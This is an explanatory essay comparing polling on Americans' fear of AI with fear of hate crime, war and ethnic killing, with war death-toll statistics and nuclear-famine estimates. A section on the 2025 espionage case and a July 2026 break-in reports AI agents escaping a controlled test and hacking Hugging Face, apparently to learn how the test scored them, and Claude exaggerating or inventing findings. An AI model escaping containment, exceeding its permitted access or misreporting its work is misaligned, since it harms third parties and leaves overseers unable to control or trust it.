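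A breakdown by race from a survey of this size would be imprecise in any case. A group that made up an eighth of the 2025 sample would have about 127 members and a margin of error of around ten points either way. A 12-point difference between two such groups would be hard to detect. Finding out whether Black or Asian Americans fear hate crime more than AI would require a survey that deliberately interviews more of them.

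Chapman has also asked about hostility toward other groups, in the form of fear. In 2025, 13.0% were afraid of white people no longer being the majority in the United States, down from 16.2%. In 2024, 12.2% feared immigrants and 8.7% feared Muslims, compared with 10.6% who feared ghosts. Some people may have been unwilling to admit to fearing other groups, even in an online form. Fear of illegal immigration was much more common but dropped from 38.7% to 28.2% in a year, the largest fall in Chapman's comparison. Donald Trump returned to office between the two surveys, which may have contributed to the drop.

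The fear of losing a white majority and the fear of white supremacists are both part of racial tension, though they differ from the fear of being attacked. They concern the same conflict from opposite sides, but a ranking lists them separately, 16 places apart. Neither item measures how bad people think race relations are in general.

A survey that YouGov carried out for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, gives little support to the theory that people who say they fear crime really fear another race. YouGov interviewed 2,121 people between 31 March and 8 April 2026 and kept 2,000 for the final data. Racial resentment and anti-immigrant sentiment generally had no association, or a very weak one, with fear of particular offences, so adding fear of murder or burglary to fear of hate crime would not give a better measure of racial tension. This finding is about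 whole groups of respondents, and some individuals may still picture a criminal of another race.

Changes in fear do not reliably follow changes in danger. Chapman University compares its results on fear of murder with crime figures, which fell by 6% in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. Fear of murder rose over the same period, despite the combined fall of about 30%. The sociologist Ed Day, a member of the survey team, thinks people were reacting to election rhetoric, which is plausible but hard to test with one survey a year. Because fear and danger can move in different directions, we cannot infer that hate crime held steady in 2024 and 2025 from the fact that fear of it did, at about 31%.

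### What a high rank means

The ranking would make a strange priority list for people who want to improve the world, a use Brancaccio suggested for it on Marketplace. In 2025 more Americans feared sharks (35.2%) than racial or hate crime, and more feared hate crime than dying (28.6%). Nearly twice as many feared the death of people they love as feared their own. When people say they are afraid, they aren't reporting the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

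The wording of an item can matter as much as its subject. Chapman's 2025 list included both "terrorist attack" and "terrorism", and 49.9% feared the first against 42.0% for the second, perhaps because an attack is easier to picture. In 2024 the gap was 9.4 points. Since two names for nearly the same danger can differ by eight or nine points, the six-point gap between world war and AI harming the political process in 2026 is weak evidence of a real difference in fear. The 2025 gap between AI and hate crime was twice as large as the gap between the two terrorism items, so wording is less likely to explain it.

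A prompted answer may not reflect a settled view either. In 2025 the Chapman team made up a conspiracy theory about a "South Dakota crash", and 43% of Americans said they believed the government was concealing what it knew about it. Christopher Bader, who helped create the survey, takes this as a sign of distrust. It also shows how readily people will endorse a worrying idea they have just heard for the first time.

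Chapman's items have no deadline, and a deadline can greatly change where AI ranks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of selected experts and leaders instead of the public, ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Chapman's respondents had to choose a period for themselves, so someone thinking of next year's election would be answering a different question from someone thinking of their grandchildren. The Forum's "adverse outcomes" can also include lost jobs and failed software along with anything worse, so fifth place doesn't mean that the experts expected a catastrophe.

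Chapman's lists of fears for 2024 and 2025 don't include human extinction. The only extinction item is about plant and animal species, whose extinction 43.5% of respondents feared in 2025. When AI comes third in a ranking of fears, readers can easily mistake this for fear of human extinction. After Brancaccio explained on air that people feared what AI would do to politics and the economy, the presenter, Kimberly Adams, teasingly summed it up as "AI destroying the world", but plenty of people could seriously draw the same conclusion. Respondents who fear that AI will harm the political process might also believe that it will kill everyone, or they might expect nothing worse than fake videos and a stolen election.

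## Whether people fear AI itself or people who use it

Two American polls in September 2026 tried to separate fear of people misusing AI from fear of AI itself. Fear of misuse was more common in both polls, but most Americans also worried about AI acting on its own. Some of the worst dangers involve both human misuse and AI acting on its own.

### One choice or two ratings

Between 24 and 27 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.) More people chose humans using AI (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Among those who chose one of the two threats, about 61% chose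 humans using AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The word "much" overstates the finding, because the question only measured which danger each person feared more, not by how much. The result would be the same if all of the 52% found the two dangers almost equally frightening.

CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about each fear separately on 16–18 September. The margin of error was 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and "even more" worried that people would use the models to harm others.

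The two polls show the same order but suggest very different levels of fear of autonomous AI. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose only one concern, so its results don't show what else worried them. Only a third chose autonomous AI, whereas more than half of those in the CBS poll feared it. If the two samples held similar views, at least 17 in every 100 Americans worried about autonomous AI without choosing it as the greater concern.

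Separate ratings lose information too. If someone is very worried about both dangers, their ratings don't show which one they think the government should deal with first. A forced choice does, but it would give the same results in a country terrified of both dangers as in one that hardly cared about either, provided people leaned the same way. A pollster who wants to know both the order and the strength of the fears has to ask people to rate each danger and to choose between the two.

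Some of the difference between the polls may also come from their wording. Quinnipiac asked about harm to "humanity", while CBS asked about harm to people. Harm to people is easier to worry about because it includes smaller harms, such as a robot crushing a factory worker or a fraudster using a cloned voice, that would not ordinarily count as harm to humanity.

"More concerned" is also ambiguous, because it mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Someone might choose human users because fraud with AI happens every day, even though they think an AI that escaped control would do far more damage. Another respondent with the same beliefs might choose the agents because that damage would be worse.

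Many respondents may not have had a clear idea of what an autonomous agent is. When asked how much they knew about AI, 34% of the 1,397 adults in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll said "just some" and 19% said "hardly anything". Some people probably chose human users because they could picture a criminal more easily than an autonomous agent, although the July break-in described below had given autonomous agents plenty of publicity by September.

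The order itself looks fairly solid. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone people at random, and some people might be embarrassed to tell a live interviewer they fear rogue machines, which would push answers towards human users. That embarrassment should be weaker in the CBS poll, which YouGov ran with members of its online panel, and CBS got the same order.

### Which people, and whose control

"Humans" can mean anyone from a teenager with a grudge to a nuclear-armed government, and a comparison with human conflict depends heavily on which of them respondents had in mind. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large share of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans. This is close to the old fear of a foreign enemy with a new weapon.

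Americans are also uneasy about their own military's use of AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Adults born between 1997 and 2008 opposed it by 69% to 24%, while those born between 1928 and 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%. On military surveillance with AI, 45% were in favour and 44% against. Opposition to AI targeting could come from fear of the software, which might pick the wrong house, or of officers, who might use it to bomb more houses.

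Distrust of AI companies also makes it harder to separate fear of AI from fear of people. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. People who think careless executives will release a dangerous system fear the system because they distrust the executives, but they could not explain this in the forced choice.

Support for keeping AI under human control does not show that people fear autonomous AI more than its misuse by humans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can consider control important without expecting to lose it.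 Human control also does not protect against misuse, since a hacker who uses AI is a human controlling it.

Poll questions about particular harms often don't say who or what is responsible. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The hacking question doesn't mention whether a person directs the AI, and by then the news had included examples of hacking by AI both with and without a person directing it.

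### Hatred on Facebook in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in mostly Buddhist Myanmar. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against Rohingya villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative, and called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

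For years before the campaign, nationalist monks, politicians and soldiers had used Facebook to portray the Rohingya as vermin and invaders. For most internet users in Myanmar, Facebook was practically the internet. The company's ranking system chose what each user saw by using machine learning to predict which posts they would react to. Posts that make people angry get reactions, so such a system can show hateful posts to more people even if nobody at the company intends it.

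The UN mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It was more cautious about how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent investigation. It also regretted that the company could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. In November 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

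Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further. It argued that the ranking and recommendation systems of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had actively amplified the hatred and that Meta had contributed substantially to the atrocities. Part of its evidence came from leaked internal documents, including one from 2019 in which staff wrote that features such as recommendations were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. That is strong evidence about how Facebook worked in general, but it can't establish how many people in Myanmar took part in or tolerated violence because of what the system showed them.

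The hatred existed before it spread on Facebook. Violence between Buddhists and Muslims in the same region in 2012 killed close to 200 people and drove about 140,000 from their homes, when very few people in Myanmar were online. In 2017 soldiers did much of the killing, and soldiers can act on orders regardless of what they have read. To measure the ranking system's effect, a researcher would need to know what people would have seen and done if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order. Nobody has published the data for that comparison. It seems safe to say that the system helped spread the hatred, but nobody can say with confidence how many deaths, if any, it caused.

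Myanmar is also an awkward example of misuse. People who wanted to harm the Rohingya exploited Facebook by posting on it, but the platform's ranking system was designed in a way that favoured such posts. The people posting did not control that system, and Facebook did not intend the result. Most people would still call this human hatred amplified by a machine, and it is the case in which AI comes closest to racial and ethnic violence.

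### Espionage in 2025 and the July 2026 break-in

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more straightforward case of misuse. It said a group that it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them and stole data. Anthropic reported no injuries or deaths.

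People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with humans stepping in only for a few important decisions. Outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little evidence for them to check its account. Anthropic itself noted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and had sometimes invented them. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how the work was divided, and the people who used the AI are still responsible for the crime.

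In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the agents had escaped a controlled test and that neither company knew at first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

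The known harm was a breach of a company's computers, with no report of anyone being hurt. The incident also did not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely difficult or impossible. The case still matters because the attack did not require anyone to hate Hugging Face, or even to have thought about it. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* adds that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September.

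People had still built the agents, set them a test and failed to contain them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS News that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry were enough to deal with such dangers. Nvidia makes its money from AI chips, so he has an interest in avoiding new rules. In effect, he holds the people behind AI agents responsible for a break-in by the agents. A court could find those people liable and still conclude that no human had decided on the attack.

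The harm recorded so far gives much more support to the 52% who chose human users. Thousands of people died in Myanmar, though how much the ranking system contributed is unknown, while the July 2026 agents broke into a company's computers. But the fears are about the future, and those agents could do things on their own that no AI system could do in 2017. A short record of small harms gives little idea of how bad later ones could be.

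### When competition over AI leads to war

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview on 12 September that he worried both about models taking actions nobody had authorised and about people misusing them (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*, 2026). Asked about slowing down while China did not, he called this "the toughest dilemma" and said his company could take much more time if there were no race. On the same programme, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was concerned about what would happen if America did not win.

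Competition of this kind could lead to war in at least two ways, the more direct being a preventive attack. A government that expects AI to give a rival a permanent military advantage may prefer to fight before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, if necessary by attacking data centres. They think the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance. But sabotage could also start a war, since a government whose data centres are attacked may well retaliate.

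No war has yet started over AI, so the evidence comes from comparisons with other technologies. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and the attack did not lead to a wider war. The case shows that states do make preventive attacks and that such attacks need not escalate. Unlike the United States and China, however, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

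Armies that fear falling behind may also install AI systems before anyone has tested them properly, including systems that warn of a nuclear attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. That system wasn't AI in the modern sense, but an AI system could make the same kind of mistake and present it more convincingly.

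In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would prevent a machine from launching missiles by itself, but a president with ten minutes to decide could still believe incorrect information from a machine.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, divides the dangers of AI into loss of control and misuse, much as Quinnipiac's question does. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026), he also compared winning an AI war to winning a nuclear war. A war that both governments stumble into because of a false warning doesn't fit either category well. The officers used the AI for its intended purpose, and it didn't act against anyone's instructions, but its warning was wrong.

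The public appears less keen on this competition than the president is, but the size of the gap again depends on how the question is asked. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. In the AP-NORC survey, respondents rated the goals separately, and slightly under half considered competing with China extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times. Many Americans evidently want to compete with China but want safety more.

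### Counting the shared cases

A nuclear war that starts because of a faulty AI warning is both a human conflict, because people built the missiles, aimed them at each other and fired them, and an AI disaster, because nobody would have fired without the faulty system. Anyone who compares the two dangers has to decide which category this war belongs in, and that decision can determine which danger appears greater.

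Suppose, as an invented example, that someone weights each danger by how much it worries them: 3 for war in which AI plays no part, 3 for AI alone, and 2 for war caused by AI. The weights add up to 8.

| Where the 2 points for war caused by AI go | Human conflict | AI |
|---|---|---|
| To human conflict | 5 | 3 |
| To AI | 3 | 5 |
| Half to each | 4 | 4 |
| To both in full | 5 | 5 |

Human conflict leads by 5 to 3, trails by 3 to 5 or ties, although this person's beliefs are the same in every row.

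The choice of rule affects which danger leads unless one danger's own weight is larger than the other danger's weight and the shared weight combined. For example, if war without AI had a weight of 6 instead of 3, human conflict would lead by 6 to 5 even if AI got all the shared points. The polls covered so far don't measure the shared weight, so we can't tell from them whether this condition holds for real respondents.

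The shared group should not include every war that involves AI, because armies already use AI and there may soon be hardly any large wars without it. A useful test is whether the war would have happened without the AI. An invasion that a government had planned for years is still an ordinary war for this purpose, even if its drones use AI. A war that starts with a false alarm from an AI system belongs in the shared group.

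The same war also passes the test for human conflict. If the two countries had not been enemies with missiles ready to fire, the false alarm would have been a technical fault that somebody repaired. With the weights above, making AI safe would remove 5 of the 8 points, or 62.5%, and so would ending human conflict. The two shares add up to 125% because wars that either change would prevent are counted twice.

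To decide what to do, it is therefore more useful to ask how much of the total danger a measure would remove than to ask which danger is greater. A more reliable warning system or a treaty that takes missiles off alert might prevent the same war, though the first looks like AI safety and the second like arms control. Pollsters could find out how people think about such cases by listing them separately, for example as "a nuclear war that starts because an AI system wrongly reports an attack".

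## What the record of war and ethnic killing shows

People who fear other humans more than AI have a strong historical case. Wars, genocides and ethnic massacres have killed tens of millions of people within living memory, and no AI system has done anything comparable. The record is long enough to estimate the chance of another very large war, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction.

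### The death tolls

| Event | Deaths | Share of the people most affected | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 48–85 million | About 14% of the Soviet population | 2.1–3.7% |
| The Holocaust, 1941–45 | 5–6 million | More than half of Europe's Jews, probably near two thirds | 0.2–0.3% |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000–1 million | About three quarters of the Tutsi | 0.01–0.02% |
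| Gaza war, from October 2023 | Over 70,000 | Over 3% of Gaza's population | About 0.001% |

The range for the Second World War comes from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which collected estimates for 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years. Its middle estimate for the war is 73 million deaths, out of a world population of 2.3 billion. The total includes the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million of Europe's roughly 9.5 million Jews.

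In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists killed most of their victims in about a hundred days. Most estimates of the death toll are between 500,000 and 800,000, while the Rwandan government gives more than a million. A toll of 800,000 would be one in 7,000 people worldwide, but about three in four of the Tutsi living in Rwanda that April were murdered.

The ranges are wide partly because historians disagree about which deaths to count. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives totals of between 10 million and 70 million for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. The widely used Correlates of War dataset lists about 111,000. It counts only battle deaths and includes none from the first phase of the rebellion.

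The Gaza figure comes from the Polish radio station RMF24, in *Rekordowa liczba konfliktów między państwami. Za nami najkrwawszy rok od dziesięcioleci* (2026). Counts of current wars differ too. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025. ACLED, another monitoring group, counted about 78,000 people killed in Ukraine that year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine world's deadliest conflict in 2025 despite US-brokered peace talks, analysis finds* (2025). ACLED published its count before the year was over and calls its figures conservative. Russia and Ukraine both keep their military losses secret.

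### The latest annual counts

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, as reported in Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). UCDP also counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, eight of them between states. Both counts are the highest since its series began in 1946. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, which is UCDP's threshold for a war.

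Deliberate attacks on civilians, which UCDP calls one-sided violence, killed about 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before. Most of them died in Sudan. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود* (2026) reports that UCDP recorded more than 60,000 civilian deaths linked to the war there and the massacres in El Fasher, a Darfur city that a paramilitary alliance captured. Many of the victims in El Fasher belonged to non-Arab peoples such as the Zaghawa.

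UCDP classifies deaths by who killed whom, not by motive, so its totals do not give an annual figure for ethnic killing. Its category of one-sided violence comes closest, but that also includes killings that are not ethnic. Therese Pettersson, who leads the project, gave two examples of one-sided violence in an interview broadcast by the American radio station KETR (2026). One was Syria, where the new government has struggled with ethnic tensions and there have been many massacres. The other was Tanzania, where the victims were people protesting after an election.

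In 2025 organised violence killed about 3 in every 100,000 people. Roughly 360,000 people are born each day, which is more than organised violence killed in the whole year. The death toll for 2026 may be considerably higher, since Lebanon24 reports that UCDP's preliminary count for January to April was nearly double the count for the same months of 2025. Even a doubled toll would be far too small to reduce the world's population.

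### How unequal wars are

The number of deaths can change so much from year to year because a few wars cause most of them. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, which means the chance that a war exceeds size x is roughly proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested Richardson's idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. Clauset revisited the results in a book chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

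That exponent describes the chance of a war of one particular size. The chance of a war larger than x has an exponent one lower, so it falls as x to the power −0.53:

chance that a war exceeds 10x, given that it exceeds x = 10^−0.53 ≈ 0.30

Of wars that kill more than 10,000 soldiers, about 30% kill more than 100,000, about 9% kill more than a million, and between 2% and 3% kill more than 10 million. Given the uncertainty in the exponent, the 30% figure could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. The same formula also gives about a 30% chance that, of two such wars picked at random, one is at least ten times deadlier than the other.

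Human height doesn't vary like this. Clauset imagines an America in which heights follow a power law but have the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The average size of a war is a poor guide to the size of any particular war. With each tenfold increase in size, there are only 30% as many wars, but each kills about ten times as many people, so their combined deaths roughly triple. In a pure power law with this exponent, the tripling never stops and the average is infinite. In real data, the average is finite but depends heavily on whether the period includes one of the few enormous wars.

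For example, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, give an average of 93,334 battle deaths for the 38 wars between states since 1946. The Second World War caused about 16.6 million battle deaths. One more war of that size would raise the average to about 517,000, more than five times the current average.

The power law must fail at some size, because no war can kill more people than exist. If Clauset's curve continued upwards forever, and wars kept starting at the historical rate of about one every two years, the chance of a war killing more than 8.2 billion soldiers, the number of people now alive, would be roughly 1.7% per century. A war with 16 billion deaths would be about 70% as likely. Both outcomes are impossible, so the 1.7% is not a valid estimate of the risk of extinction.

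Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by setting a maximum of 7.2 billion deaths, the world population when they wrote. They stretch the scale near the maximum to use standard methods for extreme events, then convert the results back. This gives a finite average of about 37 million deaths for conflicts above 145,000 deaths (scaled to the modern population), twice the 18 million from averaging the known cases.

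Cirillo and Taleb's method depends on an upper limit, the death of everyone, that no conflict has come near. By their figures, the deadliest conflict relative to world population was the Three Kingdoms period in China, which killed about 19% of humanity over at least 60 years. Even that number is doubtful. They warn that the apparent fall in China's population after a later rebellion in the eighth century may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors to count people, and the same could be true of the Three Kingdoms period. The curve relating the size of wars to their frequency has to bend down somewhere between the largest known wars and the death of everyone, but there are no data to show where.

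### Whether ethnic wars grow

Most ethnic killing happens within countries, so it matters whether internal wars grow as large as wars between states. Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared battle deaths from year to year in wars from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold increase was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. But the largest civil wars tended to become less intense, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating. Civil wars were also smaller, averaging about 21,000 battle deaths.

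This is mildly reassuring about racial and ethnic conflict, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Only 18 wars between states lasted long enough for the comparison, and battle deaths exclude massacres of civilians, and so almost everyone who died in the Rwandan genocide.

Ethnic hostility has also helped to start a world war. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were fighting. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the First World War killed 15 million to 18 million people, about 1% of humanity. Rival alliances and war plans turned the murder into a world war, and without them it might have led to a regional war or to none.

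### Whether violence has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. For recent decades, he cites the rate of battle deaths, which was almost 300 per 100,000 people per year in the Second World War. Later peaks were 22 during the Korean War, nine during the Vietnam War and five during the Iran-Iraq War.

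By that measure, 2025 was still fairly peaceful. UCDP's totals imply about 150,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving a state, or just under 2 per 100,000 people. Pinker acknowledged in an interview with the World Economic Forum that wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia, Sudan and Gaza had wiped out about 30 years of progress, but said the world was still doing better than in the 1950s to 1980s.

Cirillo and Taleb object that several decades without a major war prove very little, because the worst wars are so rare. In their data, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths began about 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. If such wars come at random at that rate, there is about a 50% chance of going 60 years without one, even if the underlying danger has not changed. They conclude that the data neither support nor refute a structural decline in violence.

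Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his book already had 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends in war, and a dozen more on the extreme variation in war sizes. Part of the disagreement is over the term "long peace". The economist Michael Spagat points out that it originally meant only the absence of war between great powers after 1945, whereas Cirillo and Taleb use it for a decline of war in general.

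The political scientist Bear Braumoeller went further than Cirillo and Taleb in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-term decline in several measures of war over 200 years, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). The one encouraging change was that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. He estimated that if humans keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. Battle deaths in the Second World War were about 0.7% of the world's population, by the Correlates of War count.

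Dan Reiter, another political scientist, mostly accepted this analysis in his review, *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), but was more hopeful. He noted that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Ukraine, and that the world had not had 17 such years since before Napoleon. That run ended about two months after his review appeared, when Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine followed in 2022. (UCDP's eight conflicts between states in 2025 are not all wars by Reiter's standard, since UCDP includes clashes with as few as 25 battle deaths and his data require 500.)

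Clauset asked how surprising the years after 1945 would be if nothing had changed. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before that. To simulate other histories, he kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars in his data and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

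He then calculated that the peace would have to last at least another 100–140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Counting from 2003, when his data end, that would be between about 2100 and 2145.

Clauset's test would need another century of data to detect a decline, so it can't show that no decline has happened. He acknowledges that his sample is small, and says only that any change in the causes of war cannot have been dramatic. His model, which assumes no change, gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. That figure is too high if war has become less likely.

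Fagan and colleagues used a different method and did find changes. They searched the data for dates at which the pattern of war deaths shifted, without choosing any date in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. This is evidence against the view that the pattern never changes. But the shift around 1950 could mean the world returned to normal after 40 exceptionally violent years, which is a weaker claim than Pinker's.

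Both sides also have to choose between total deaths and deaths relative to population. Pinker uses rates, which approximate an ordinary person's risk. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. His objection is reasonable for studying the causes of war, but the relevant figure for extinction is the share of humanity that dies, and the decline since 1945 looks largest by that measure.

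### From large wars to extinction

Even if Braumoeller is right and war is as dangerous as ever, the record contains nothing close to human extinction. The world's population was larger in 1950 than in 1939. Even the perpetrators of the genocides in the table intended their own group to survive.

The best argument for relying on base rates is that people can easily invent a convincing story about a disaster that has never happened. They have told such stories about many new technologies, and none of those technologies has ended humanity. Base rates provide a way to check these stories. War has killed people in every year of UCDP's records, so it is an established cause of mass death. There is no similar record for AI catastrophes because none has happened. Someone who has to divide a limited amount of worry or money can reasonably give more to war, which killed 244,600 people last year.

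This argument is very strong for harms short of extinction, and strongest for ethnic killing, where Rwanda, Darfur and Myanmar are recent cases with known victims. A person who fears racial violence more than AI because of what has already happened to people like them is reasoning well from good evidence.

The argument is much weaker for extinction, because a count of zero means little over a short period. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, not quite four years ago. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 50% in each of four years, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of getting through all four without one. The lack of a catastrophe so far therefore rules out only extremely high risks, and the systems in use during that time were much less capable than those that companies hope to build.

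By the same arithmetic, the record on nuclear war is weak evidence about future risk. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war. Even if the risk had been a constant 3.8% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through those 77 years without one, yet at that rate a nuclear war within the next century would be almost certain. The thousands of years of war before 1945 are little help in estimating this risk, since no army then could destroy a distant city in half an hour. Cirillo and Taleb think that modern weapons and connections between countries now make it possible to kill the entire world population, though this claim can't be tested with their data on past wars.

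Extinction also poses a distinct problem because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Any surviving population will count zero such extinctions in its past, whether it faced little risk or was lucky.

People disagree more deeply about which past events are comparable to advanced AI. If AI is one more technology, the base rate for extinction is zero, because none of the many earlier technologies has wiped out humanity. If it is more like the arrival of a more capable species, the precedents are worse, since many large animals died out after humans reached their continents, probably in part because of humans. Both comparisons are loose, because AI systems are tools that people design but may come to act against their designers. Even if two people agree on every death toll in the table, one who uses only the first comparison will probably rank war above AI, while one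 who uses only the second may well rank AI above war.

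## Whether a war or an AI system could kill everyone

No past war came close to killing everyone, so researchers studying whether a war could do so have to reason from possible causes of extinction rather than from past death tolls. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a cause of extinction would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the different environments where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to find a defence in time.

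Killing most people is much easier than killing all of them. If a disaster killed 80% of the world's 8.2 billion people, about the toll in the worst nuclear war described below, more than 1.6 billion would survive. It would take nine such disasters in a row to bring the population below 5,000, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction. The odds of survival wouldn't stay the same each time, since hunger and disorder could make survivors easier to kill, but the last of them would probably live in the safest places. Still, a plausible route to extinction needs a cause that keeps killing after most people are dead.

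### From burning cities to famine

Explosions alone would not kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the world's stock at about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, and many people live far from any likely target. The main danger to them comes from the fires that the explosions would start.

Burning cities produce soot, fine black particles that absorb sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years, spread around the world and block some sunlight. The land then cools, less rain falls and harvests fail.

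The estimates of billions of deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites come from a 2022 famine study. The study ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people each country could still feed.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
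| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and weapons also hit China. In every row, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the bombs kill. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons.

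With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by nearly 15 °C at the worst point, and the crops yield about 90% less three to four years after the war. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age.

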